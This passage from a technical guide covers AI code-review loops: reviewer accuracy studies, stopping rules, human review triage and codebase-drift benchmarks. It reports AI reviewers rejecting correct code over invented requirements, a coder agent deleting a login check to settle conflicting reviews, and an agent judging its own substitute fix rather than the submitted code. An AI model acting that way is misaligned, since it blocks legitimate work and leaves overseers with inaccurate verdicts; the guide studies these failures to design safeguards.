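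A program can check part of the reviewer's answer. It can compare the list from step 1 with the files Git reports as added, and confirm that every cited file and line exists. If a new file is missing from the list, the review is incomplete and should run again.

### Reviewing the second mailer

Here is the mailer as the coder might have written it:

```diff
+ # services/alert_mailer.py
+ import logging, os, time
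+ import requests
+
+ def send_alert(address, item, price):
+     message = {"to": address, "subject": f"{item} now costs {price}"}
+     for attempt in range(3):
+         if requests.post(os.environ["MAIL_API"], json=message).ok:
+             logging.info("price alert sent to %s", address)
+             return
+         time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
+     raise RuntimeError("price alert not sent")
```

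Step 1 shows that the change adds one new file and no new dependency, since the shop already uses `requests`. It also shows that the change may store data in one place, the log entry on line 9.

For step 2, the reviewer searches by what the file does and by the outside service it uses. Searching by the new function's name would work poorly, because a duplicate usually has a different name from the original.

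```
git grep -niE "mail|MAIL_API" -- '*.py' ':!services/alert_mailer.py'
```

The results include these lines:

```
notifications/email.py:3:MAIL_API = os.environ["MAIL_API"]
notifications/email.py:14:def send_email(customer, text):
services/orders.py:41:    send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled")
```

The shop already has a function that sends email through the same provider, and the order service uses it. Step 3 finds no edited tests. The remaining steps produce two results:

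```
BREACH        services/alert_mailer.py:5
Conflicts     notifications/email.py:14, send_email()
Rule          "Do not send email except through `notifications/`."
Consequence   Later changes to how the shop sends email, such as an
              unsubscribe check, will not apply to price alerts.
```

CANNOT TELL   services/alert_mailer.py:9
Question      This line writes a customer's address to the log. Does
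              "Do not keep customer data outside PostgreSQL" cover logs?
```

The first goes back to the coder, and the second goes to a person, whose answer becomes a new line in the context file so the question shouldn't come up again.

Suppose the context file had not included the rule about `notifications/`. The search would still have found `send_email`, but the shop might have a reason for a second mailer, such as a separate provider for marketing. The reviewer should then have answered "cannot tell" and cited both locations.

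### How well models detect design violations

Models do well when given a specific decision and asked whether the code follows it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) covers 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a program retrieved the five most similar pieces of code. A model then answered that the code followed the decision, that it didn't, or that the question couldn't be answered from code. Three other models judged the same material and the first model's answer.

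The researchers checked 305 decisions by hand. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%, but it depended on the type of case. This table gives the share of each type that each model labelled correctly:

| Correct answer | Marco-o1 | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code complies | 100% | 96% | 98% | 79% |
| Code doesn't comply | 88% | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Code can't settle it | 69% | 64% | 67% | 92% |

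Three of the four models missed about a third of the cases where they should have answered "cannot tell". Llama caught most of these cases, but it gave that answer so freely that it was wrong 42% of the time. Allowing "cannot tell" in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will use it well.

The models did best when a decision was explicit and visible in code. For example, an import of `sqlite3` contradicts the decision "Store customer data in PostgreSQL". Code doesn't show whether a project follows "Run the backend on four servers with separate disks", because the evidence is in the deployment settings or in somebody's head. Of the 92 cases that models misjudged, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, 26% broad principles, and 17% how modules interact.

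All four models were small, with 8 to 15 billion parameters, so current models would probably score higher. The accuracy figures are also questionable because, under the instructions, a decision counted as broken if the five retrieved pieces showed no trace of it, even though the relevant code could have been elsewhere. And the three later models saw the first one's answer, so their agreement with it is weak confirmation.

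Reviewer agents do much worse when they have to notice the design question themselves. Zhang and colleagues turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests, gave each AI tool's review to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revision passed. Claude Code's reviews led to a pass for 32.1% of the comments and Codex's for 20.1%. Four tools together reached 41.5%. On maintainability, which includes consistency with a project's own practices, individual tools reached only 7.9% to 27.0%, and their results on design were also low.

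Two annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled comments from the tools useful. But the tools commented more than people did on robustness and testing, and less on design. The tools' scores may be somewhat too low, because most of the tests inspected the source text and could fail a good fix that was written differently.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores only design findings. Its benchmark has 79 design trade-offs that human reviewers raised about 72 sets of kernel patches. In one example, two functions clear memory correctly, but one is faster and the other lets the processor switch tasks more often. Every tool tested ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and was told to look for such trade-offs.

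| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 0.087 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| OpenCode | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| Codex | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| Sashiko, built for the Linux kernel | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| DesignLore | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

DesignLore, the researchers' own system, adds a collection of past design decisions and a fixed procedure to OpenCode. The decisions alone raised OpenCode's F1 from 0.173 to 0.184, and sorting them by topic raised it to 0.192. The largest gain, to 0.259, came from making the agent list possible concerns and then check each one against the current code. This is good evidence for giving a reviewer a procedure as well as documents.

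*OpenCodeReview* (2026) assigns each changed file to a separate agent and forbids comments about other files. This may contribute to its low score, since design problems often involve several files, but nobody has tested this.

Choosing between two defensible designs is harder than spotting a broken written rule, so these scores probably understate what a reviewer could do with the shop's context file. Even so, the gap between these results and those for the decision records is large. A reviewer is much more reliable when asked "does this follow decision 4?" than when asked whether the design is good, so the prompt has it compare each item with the rules.

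The benchmarks cover duplication less. *CR-Bench* (2026) and its successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), sort defects by root cause, impact and severity, with no category for duplicated code. *AACR-Bench* has four categories (security, defects, maintainability and performance) and mentions architecture only as a cause of poor performance. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) measures duplication in the code that coding agents write. None of them measures how often reviewers would catch a duplicate like the second mailer.

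### Correct code that reviewers reject

A reviewer can also reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix.

Nearly half of the models' 4,190 explanations for false rejections cited a logic error that wasn't there. Another 14% cited a violation of a requirement that the model had made up.

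These were older models, and some of the programs labeled correct were wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the programs first. The new models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and fix. After further corrections to the labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for an explanation and fix still led to more wrong rejections, but the increase was much smaller than it first appeared.

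Farrag also tried a full coding agent, Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was allowed to run code. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2% (95% interval 12.7% to 25.3%). Some of those 26 may have had real faults, since later checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit.

The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. A passing fix doesn't prove that the original was broken, so a reviewer that reports faulty behaviour should show an input on which the submitted code fails.

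If most changes are sound, even a modest rate of false rejection produces a lot of false alarms. With the agent's rates and 10 faulty changes in every 100:

```
faulty changes rejected:    10 × 100%   = 10
correct changes rejected:   90 × 18.2%  ≈ 16
rejections that are wrong:  16 / 26     ≈ 62%
```

Narrower grounds for rejection reduce false alarms but may let more faults through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) told three Claude 5.5 models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. The models had the issue, the repository and tools, but not the coder's messages. They rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%), but the share of wrong patches they accepted ranged from 45% for Opus at high effort to 78% for Haiku at low effort.

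Those patches had already passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, so they were harder to judge than Farrag's short programs. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked something the issue didn't require. The studies measured correctness, so the balance could be different for design findings.

### How a loop adds needless code

In the coding loop outlined at the start, the coder can't dispute a rejection and can only write another diff. Every false objection therefore pushes it to change something, and the easiest change is usually an addition.

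Suppose the coder has stored saved searches correctly in PostgreSQL. The reviewer objects that a customer could save thousands of them, although the request sets no limit. The coder adds a limit, a setting to configure it and an error message. In the next round, the reviewer has more code to examine and asks what happens when someone lowers the limit below the number of searches a customer has already saved. The coder adds a clean-up job. The reviewer then approves the code, which gives the shop a limit on saved searches that nobody requested.

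Running the review again doesn't reliably clear a false objection. When Farrag repeated 167 rejections of correct programs, only 28 became acceptances.

Editing correct code can also break it. Of 406 fixes that Farrag's six reviewers proposed for programs labelled correct, 71 failed the tests or didn't run. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) looked at 18 correct answers that a model had rejected when reviewing its own work. The model returned the same answer 15 times, and the three answers it changed all became wrong. A loop that requires a new diff after every rejection wouldn't let the model keep a correct answer unchanged, as it did those 15 times.

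### Panels of reviewers

Adding reviewers multiplies the chances of a false objection if every one of them must approve. For k reviewers that each wrongly reject a share f of correct changes, and whose mistakes are unrelated:

```
P(at least one false rejection) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

f = 18%:   1 reviewer 18%,   3 reviewers 45%,   6 reviewers 70%
```

Real reviewers share some mistakes, so the increase would be smaller.

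Reviewers with different jobs can also contradict each other. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a small test in which a coder built an administrative endpoint that at first let anyone delete database records. After reviewers for security and access control objected, the coder added a login check and a role check.

A product reviewer, whose job was to flag anything beyond the specification, then reported the login check as a high-severity problem because it wasn't in the specification. The coder received all the findings in an unranked list and resolved the conflict by deleting the check, which left the endpoint open again.

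Contrast Security sells security products, and it describes one incident without reporting how often this happened, so the case shows only that the failure is possible. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a design reviewer could cause the same trouble by requesting a layer that a simplicity reviewer then recommends removing.

The company also had four reviewers examine six specifications before any code was written. They flagged the four specifications with deliberate flaws, but also found problems in the two that were supposed to be secure. At least one of those findings described a known type of vulnerability. But because the reviewers objected to all six specifications, the test didn't show that they can approve a good one.

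For design review, one reviewer with the rules and a search tool is a better starting point than several reviewers. If a team uses several, something other than the coder must settle conflicts between them.

### Stopping rules and disputed findings

The rules below follow from these failures. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Situation | What the loop does |
|---|---|
| A finding lacks a valid location, or cites neither a rule nor existing code | Moves it to the suggestions |
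| The coder disagrees with a finding | Lets it keep the code and reply with a file and line that refute the finding |
| The reviewer still objects after that reply | Asks a person, and records the answer as a rule |
| Two findings conflict | Follows the written rule, or asks a person if there is none |
| A finding asks the coder to remove a security control | Asks a person, unless the finding comes from the security review |
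| A revision adds a file, package, store or feature that the plan doesn't name | Sends the plan back for approval |
| A later round raises something new about unchanged lines | Blocks the change only for a breach of a written rule |
| No breach or open question remains | Approves, whatever suggestions are left |
| A breach remains after three rounds | Stops and hands the change to a person |

The limit of three rounds is a judgment call. Contrast Security recommends bringing in a person after two or three rounds because, it says, continued disagreement usually means the specification is unclear, which another round of review can't fix.

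The rule about unplanned additions would have stopped the limit on saved searches before it led to a clean-up job. Some additions a reviewer asks for will be worthwhile, but those should be planned like any other feature.

Teams should also expect to overrule their reviewer regularly. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, an AI review tool. Some of the rejected comments were false, while others were redundant, out of scope or at odds with how the project worked.

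A team can test its reviewer on changes for which it already knows the correct verdict. It could take ten merged changes that still look sound, copy each one, add an architectural breach to each copy, and have the agent review all twenty in fresh sessions. The breaches should include a duplicated module and a skipped layer as well as a swapped database. Ten of each is enough to show whether the reviewer approves or rejects nearly everything, but not to estimate its error rates closely. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one of the ten sound changes, its true rate of wrong rejections could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

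## Deciding which changes a person reads

The loop already sends people plans that add a store or a package, findings that the coder disputes, and questions that the reviewer can't answer. If the same people also have to read every diff, they will soon fall behind a loop that merges dozens of changes a day. Some changes will merge unread, so the team should choose which ones.

Most teams don't seem to have decided which changes a person should read. The survey that Kerner covered, released by the engineering-management publication LeadDev in November 2026, had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Only 14% said their organisations have clearly defined, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review their own code. Most respondents (82%) said people still review most or all of the AI-generated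 code before it merges. But only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the architecture, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits if teams think their own reviews are poor. The percentages are rough, but the 18% should concern any team that relies on human reviewers to check design.

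When a team doesn't choose which changes a person reads, the volume of changes determines which ones get read. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from another vendor, Faros AI. As their teams moved to heavy AI use, pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% because reviewers couldn't keep up.

### The Claude Code team's process

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team behind Claude Code chose which changes a person reads. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (commits that undo an earlier change).

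| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, build and style checks, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context |
| Required checks | The build server runs types, tests and packaging on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge |
| Code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the surviving findings go on the pull request in order of severity |
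| Security review | A separate pass, whose open findings also block the merge |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve |
| Merge queue | The checks run again with the change applied to the latest code |
| Release | Anthropic's staff use the change first, behind a switch called a feature flag, and then it goes out gradually |
| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, and turn off the flag or revert the change |

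A person must review changes to some paths whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), these paths include billing code, the program that updates Claude Code, and the files that configure the automated checks.

The vote on findings reduces false alarms but cannot catch a fault that no agent reported. If none of the bug hunters checks where the saved searches are stored, a mistake there will not come up for a vote.

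A similar limit applies to how the team improves its reviewer. The team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if it raises the score on those tests. This is more disciplined than what most teams do, but the test set leaves out drift that hasn't caused an incident.

The process has also had problems that other teams can learn from. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A design reviewer has to read old code to find duplicates, but if it can also object to that code, it will rarely run out of objections. According to InfoQ, the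 team says it still lacks one control.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. Paddo's logs include 51 reviews by Codex, Grok or Gemini of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug. The result is, in paddo's words, "a signal, not a benchmark." Twelve of the 29 came from one pull request, and some of the bugs were introduced by commits made between the two reviews.

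The SQLite module could pass the first six stages if nobody had written down the storage rule. The release stage is more likely to catch it, because if the shop's staff used the feature on all four servers, searches would go missing and someone would probably complain within a day. The second mailer would pass even the release stage because it works on the day it merges.

### Whether reverts reveal drift

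From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Some invented starting numbers show what that means:

```
June:        1,000 merged × 5% reverted = 50 reverts
September:   2,000 merged × 3% reverted = 60 reverts
```

If the volume had exactly doubled and the share of changes reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have handled 20% more reverts than before. Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number may have risen or fallen. But the average change became less likely to be reverted, which is good evidence that working faster didn't make changes more likely to cause obvious breakage. The team had no comparison group, so better models could explain part of the fall. And unless the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge, September's changes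 had less time to fail than June's.

The figures show much less about drift. A revert works for a change that fails soon after it merges, before anything else depends on it. Suppose the team finds that the second mailer, merged two months ago, ignores the new unsubscribe check in `notifications`. The team will fix that with a new commit rather than revert a feature that customers use, so the change that caused the problem is counted as a success. If the team reverts anything, it may be the unsubscribe check, which was correct.

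*Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) gives data on how little such measures can pick up. Cate had Claude turn 20 months of review comments from one open-source team into 57 checks, then apply them to about 500 pull requests from the previous six weeks. Claude found about 700 problems, 71% of which no human or bot had raised in review. It could follow 345 of these missed problems through later code changes, and in 20 cases a bug fix or revert touched the same lines. About 17 such cases would be expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests.

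So missing a problem in review made almost no difference to whether someone soon had to fix that code. Many of the problems may not have mattered. But Cate followed each pull request for only 2 to 42 days, and points out that the comparison leaves out the slower harm from architectural mismatches. A team that watches only reverts and incidents misses this harm too, since code can drift a lot in a month with few of either.

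### Approval by risk score

Meta sorts changes by risk on a much larger scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000 of them. A change from an approved AI source can merge with no human review if it passes three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude some code outright, such as open-source code and code under financial-reporting law.
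2. A model trained on past changes scores how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. Depending on the source's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of diffs go through.
3. A language model reads the diff. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests.

Diffs that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These ratios sound like proof that automatic review is safer than human review, but RADAR chooses the changes that were least likely to fail anyway. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk score can work, in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. From that one can work out what sorting does on its own:

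```
flagged diffs:     60% of incidents / 10% of diffs = 6 times the average rate
all other diffs:   40% of incidents / 90% of diffs ≈ 0.44 times the average
difference:        6 / 0.44 ≈ 13.5 times
```

The unflagged diffs would be about 13.5 times safer before any reviewer had looked at either group. Adams and colleagues say their comparison isn't causal, but they do show that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes this way without an obvious rise in harm.

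However, a score trained on incidents is a poor guide to design. A new module that nothing else uses yet can't break much when it merges, so it may well look safe. RADAR's third layer is closer to what a team needs, because "substantial structural changes" disqualify a diff from automatic approval. This works only if the model recognises a structural change, so it helps to name the structures in advance.

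### The argument over reading code

Some developers would take people out of the diff entirely. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, tells readers to stop reading diffs unless they work on truly critical code, where failure might cost lives. In Bronsdon's own loop, one agent writes a change and runs the automated checks, and models from other companies review it. A lead model then verifies their findings, reruns everything on the final commit and decides whether the change is ready. Bronsdon sets the task and its constraints at the start, and settles the judgment calls that the lead model passes on. (A company that sells memory for AI agents sponsored the newsletter, and Bronsdon has consulted for a firm that supplies some of the models in the loop.)

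Cate's figures support this view more than one might expect. People raised 43% of the problems that needed judgment, but only 22% of the style problems, 9% of the missing tests and 5% of what an automated check could have caught. Individual reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the pull requests they read, and only half of them ever raised the architecture rule that came up most often. The 43% is probably too high, because the agents that counted the problems could see the review history. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a change fits the design, at least when nobody asked that person a specific question about it.

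One reason to keep reading changes is that review also helps people understand the system. Osmani argues in his essay that teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. How much this matters depends on what breaks if the code fails, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. A solo developer with no users can skip the reading, which a team with a ten-year-old system can't do. Osmani, Lunt and Wang also count shared understanding as one of the two purposes of review, although InfoQ reports that they claim nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code.

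These last two sources aren't independent. Osmani publishes on code review separately but is also an author of the Anthropic post, and later wrote *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) for the same blog. Anthropic also has a product to sell. In November 2026 it launched a set of agents that review pull requests, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

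The two sides mainly disagree about where a person should get their knowledge of the system. Bronsdon's loop still needs someone to write the constraints and settle the hard cases. A person who hasn't looked at the shop's system for six months may not remember that its four servers have separate disks, and will then do both badly. But reading every diff is a slow way to keep that knowledge. Reading plans, decision records and the few diffs that change the structure probably teaches more per hour, though nobody seems to have measured this.

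A team with good checks can therefore reasonably stop reading most diffs, but not all of them. To catch drift, it has to choose which changes to read by how hard they will be to undo. Bronsdon's exception covers critical infrastructure instead, so the SQLite module would merge unread, because saved searches are nowhere near critical.

### A triage table for design risk

A rough calculation shows which changes deserve the time:

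```
time saved by reading = chance the change is wrong
                        × chance the reader notices
                        × time needed to repair it later
```

Suppose that reading a change takes 10 minutes, 5% of changes are wrong, and a reader notices half of the mistakes. Wrong button text can be corrected later in 10 minutes, so reading that change saves 15 seconds on average. If a new data store is wrong, moving the data and code half a year later might take three working days, or 24 hours, so reading that change saves 36 minutes on average. A person should therefore read the data store change and skip the button text.

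The formula doesn't include the number of changed lines. Similarly, *Code Review That Scales* (2025) says that a small internal tool may hold a credential that can change production data, and that the tool's size is no reason to skip that part.

The repair gets expensive when data or other code builds up on top of the mistake. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorisation rules, database schemas and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. Gill's list is about failures. For drift, it needs some additions:

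| Change | What builds up on it | What the person decides | Where a program looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New store | Data | Could the existing database hold this? | Storage imports, data file paths, new services in the deployment files |
| New dependency | Code that calls it | Does the project already have something for this job? | The package list and import lines |
| Schema change | Data in the new form, and code that expects it | Does the data belong here, and what deletes it? | `migrations/`, and `CREATE TABLE` or `ALTER TABLE` anywhere else |
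| New top-level module | Later features that copy or extend it | Should an existing module do this? | Added folders that aren't on the approved list |
| Edited rule file | Every later session and check | Did the team agree to this rule? | Context files, decision records, conformance checks, the approval policy |

The last row protects the others, because a coder can add `sqlite3` to the list of approved stores with a one-word edit, and every later check will then accept SQLite.

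If the approved plan names the addition, a person has already decided on it, and someone only has to confirm that the diff matches the plan. An addition that isn't in the plan should block the merge until a person has read it.

GitHub and similar sites can enforce part of this. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a check, in beta as of November 2026, that reads a policy file and reports how many people still have to approve a pull request. In the shop, the policy might be:

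```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Schema, packages and design rules need a second person."
    paths: ["migrations/**", "requirements.txt", "AGENTS.md", "CLAUDE.md",
            "decisions/**", "checks/**", ".claude/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The rule requires two people because the author can count as one of them. With `seats: 1`, a developer whose agent wrote the change could be the only person to approve it, and with `seats: 0`, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone reading it. The program reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it. The check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check in GitHub.

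In observe mode, the program reports what the policy would decide but normally doesn't enforce it. A week or two of this shows whether the team has time to read the changes its table flags. At ten minutes per change, two people who each spend an hour a day can read 12 changes a day. If the table flags 30 a day, the team should find out which row flags the most changes and try to settle more of those cases in the plan, because people who have to read 30 changes in that time will skim.

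### The saved searches in the table

| Row | SQLite version | Correct PostgreSQL version |
|---|---|---|
| New store | Yes, `sqlite3` and `DB_PATH` | No |
| New dependency | No, it comes with Python | No |
| Schema change | Yes, `CREATE TABLE` outside a migration | Yes, one migration |
| New top-level module | Yes, `storage/` | No |
| Edited rule file | No | No |

A person reads both versions, because the table is for choosing which changes are worth reading, not for judging whether they are right. If the approved plan named the new PostgreSQL table, the reader can confirm the correct version in a minute. The original plan named no database, so the SQLite version has to wait. The reader can ignore the retry loop and the test and go straight to `DB_PATH = "saved_searches.db"`. Anyone who knows that the shop runs on four servers can reject the change at that line, but someone who doesn't might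 approve it, which is the practical reason to keep at least one person familiar with the system.

The policy file alone would require a second person to review the correct version, which edits `migrations/`, but not the SQLite version, whose folder didn't exist when the team wrote the list. Path rules protect only the parts of a system that a team already knows about, so the loop should run the driver, store and folder checks from earlier to catch new folders and stores. If a check fails and the coder believes the addition is justified, the loop should send the failed check to a person rather than accept the coder's argument.

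The table leaves a second mailer in `services/`, or a text file full of customer data, to the reviewer agent. A person can estimate how often the agent misses such things by reading a few randomly chosen unflagged changes each week and checking whether each one duplicates something or keeps data somewhere odd. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect. If 30 such changes contain no breach, the true rate could still be almost 10%, because a 10% rate would produce a clean sample of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

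## Checking the whole codebase at intervals

Reading a sample of changes each week shows how often a single change breaks the design, but it misses drift that is visible only when many changes are taken together.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program called forge and then extended it seven times. Its `main()` function grew from 38 lines in the first version to 240 in the last, where seven nearly identical pairs of branches handled seven command-line options. The function became more complex at every step, but someone reviewing only one step would probably have seen working code in the same style as the code around it.

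Parallel work creates duplicates that no reviewer could have found. Suppose two coders start from the same version of the shop's code and each writes a function that formats prices. When the reviewers search the repository, neither finds a duplicate, because the other function hasn't merged yet.

Even rare mistakes become likely over enough changes. If a share p of merged changes adds a duplicate, and the changes are independent:

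```
P(at least one duplicate after n changes) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 2%:   10 changes 18%,   50 changes 64%,   100 changes 87%
```

A loop that merges 20 changes a day will have merged 50 in two and a half days, so someone has to check the whole codebase from time to time.

### What happens when agents extend their own code

The forge program comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to measure this kind of decline. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from a specification. At each later checkpoint, a fresh session gets new requirements and has to extend the previous session's code.

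In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version searches only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design.

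Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and scored their code at each checkpoint for structural erosion and verbosity. No model solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function branches or loops. Each function gets a "mass", and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

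```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

A program with three functions could look like this:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass | Above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 | No |
| B | 6 | 36 | 6 × 6 = 36 | No |
| C | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 | Yes |

The total mass is 206, so erosion is 150/206, or 0.73. The cutoff matters a lot in a program this small. If someone split function C into two functions with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would fall to zero, whether or not the split made the code easier to understand.

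Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that does both is counted once. If a program has 200 lines, and 50 are duplicates and 40 match a pattern, including 20 that do both, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 20)/200, or 0.35.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Structural duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from copying.

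### What the two scores leave out

These scores measure concentrated complexity and repetition, so they don't detect broken layers or a swapped data store. The SQLite module from the saved-searches example has three short, simple functions with a combined mass of about 15. Adding them to the program in the table would improve its erosion score from 0.73 to 0.68, even though the change loses customers' data. A simple route that calls a repository directly wouldn't raise erosion either.

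The scores are also poor predictors of results at the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed that checkpoint's tests (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with the checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated much more strongly with cost (0.50). High erosion may still make code harder for people to read, but the benchmark didn't test that.

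A high verbosity score can also be deliberate. The widely used `transformers` library scores 0.45, about the average for agents' code, largely because each of its models has its own copy of similar files.

### Human projects and better prompts

To find out whether this decline is specific to agents, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
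|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

Most human projects also became more repetitive over time. They differed from the agents' code most in how repetitive they were and how fast the repetition grew. The speeds are hard to compare because a step for an agent is a whole set of new requirements, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. The agents were also writing new programs, and their instructions were to solve the specification, with no mention of quality.

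Asking for quality helped at the start. One prompt told the agents to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults:

| Model | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

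The agents began with cleaner code, but it then mostly got worse at about the same rate as before. Only GPT 5.4 with this prompt ended with better code than it started with. A second prompt, which required a plan before any code, also made the initial code better but didn't stop the decline. A good context file therefore delays quality problems, but it doesn't replace checking the whole codebase later.

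### Studies that seem to disagree

Larsen and Moghaddam found no comparable decline in architecture. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, they followed 74 established Java projects that had started using coding agents and 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. They compared how the two groups changed over the same months to separate the effect of agents from the ageing that most projects go through.

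The study counted four kinds of architectural smell, meaning patterns of dependencies that tend to make a system hard to change. These were packages that depend on each other in a circle, packages that depend on less stable ones, components that connect to too many others, and oversized packages. In the six months after adoption, the number of smells rose by 1.1%, but the interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so the result is indistinguishable from no change.

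The code grew by 12.8% over the same period, so the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. The projects had just as many smells as before, spread over more code, so this drop is not evidence that their architecture improved.

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that more capable models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code. The conclusion rests on two experiments. In the first, five models each solved 90 programming-contest problems. The largest, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote 11 overlong functions, compared with 7 by a smaller version of the same model, none by Llama 3.3 and 1 in the human solutions. Some of the larger models' long functions were serious attempts at problems that no model could solve, for which smaller models wrote short, inadequate code.

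The evidence on coupling comes from the second experiment, in which a team of agents built five applications from scratch, each at four levels of detail. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Coder 480B, so this experiment can't show that more capable models do worse. It found a rank correlation of 0.94 between an application's lines of code and its number of architectural smells. That could simply reflect the fact that larger programs have more of almost everything. If every application had five smells per thousand lines, the rank correlation would be 1.

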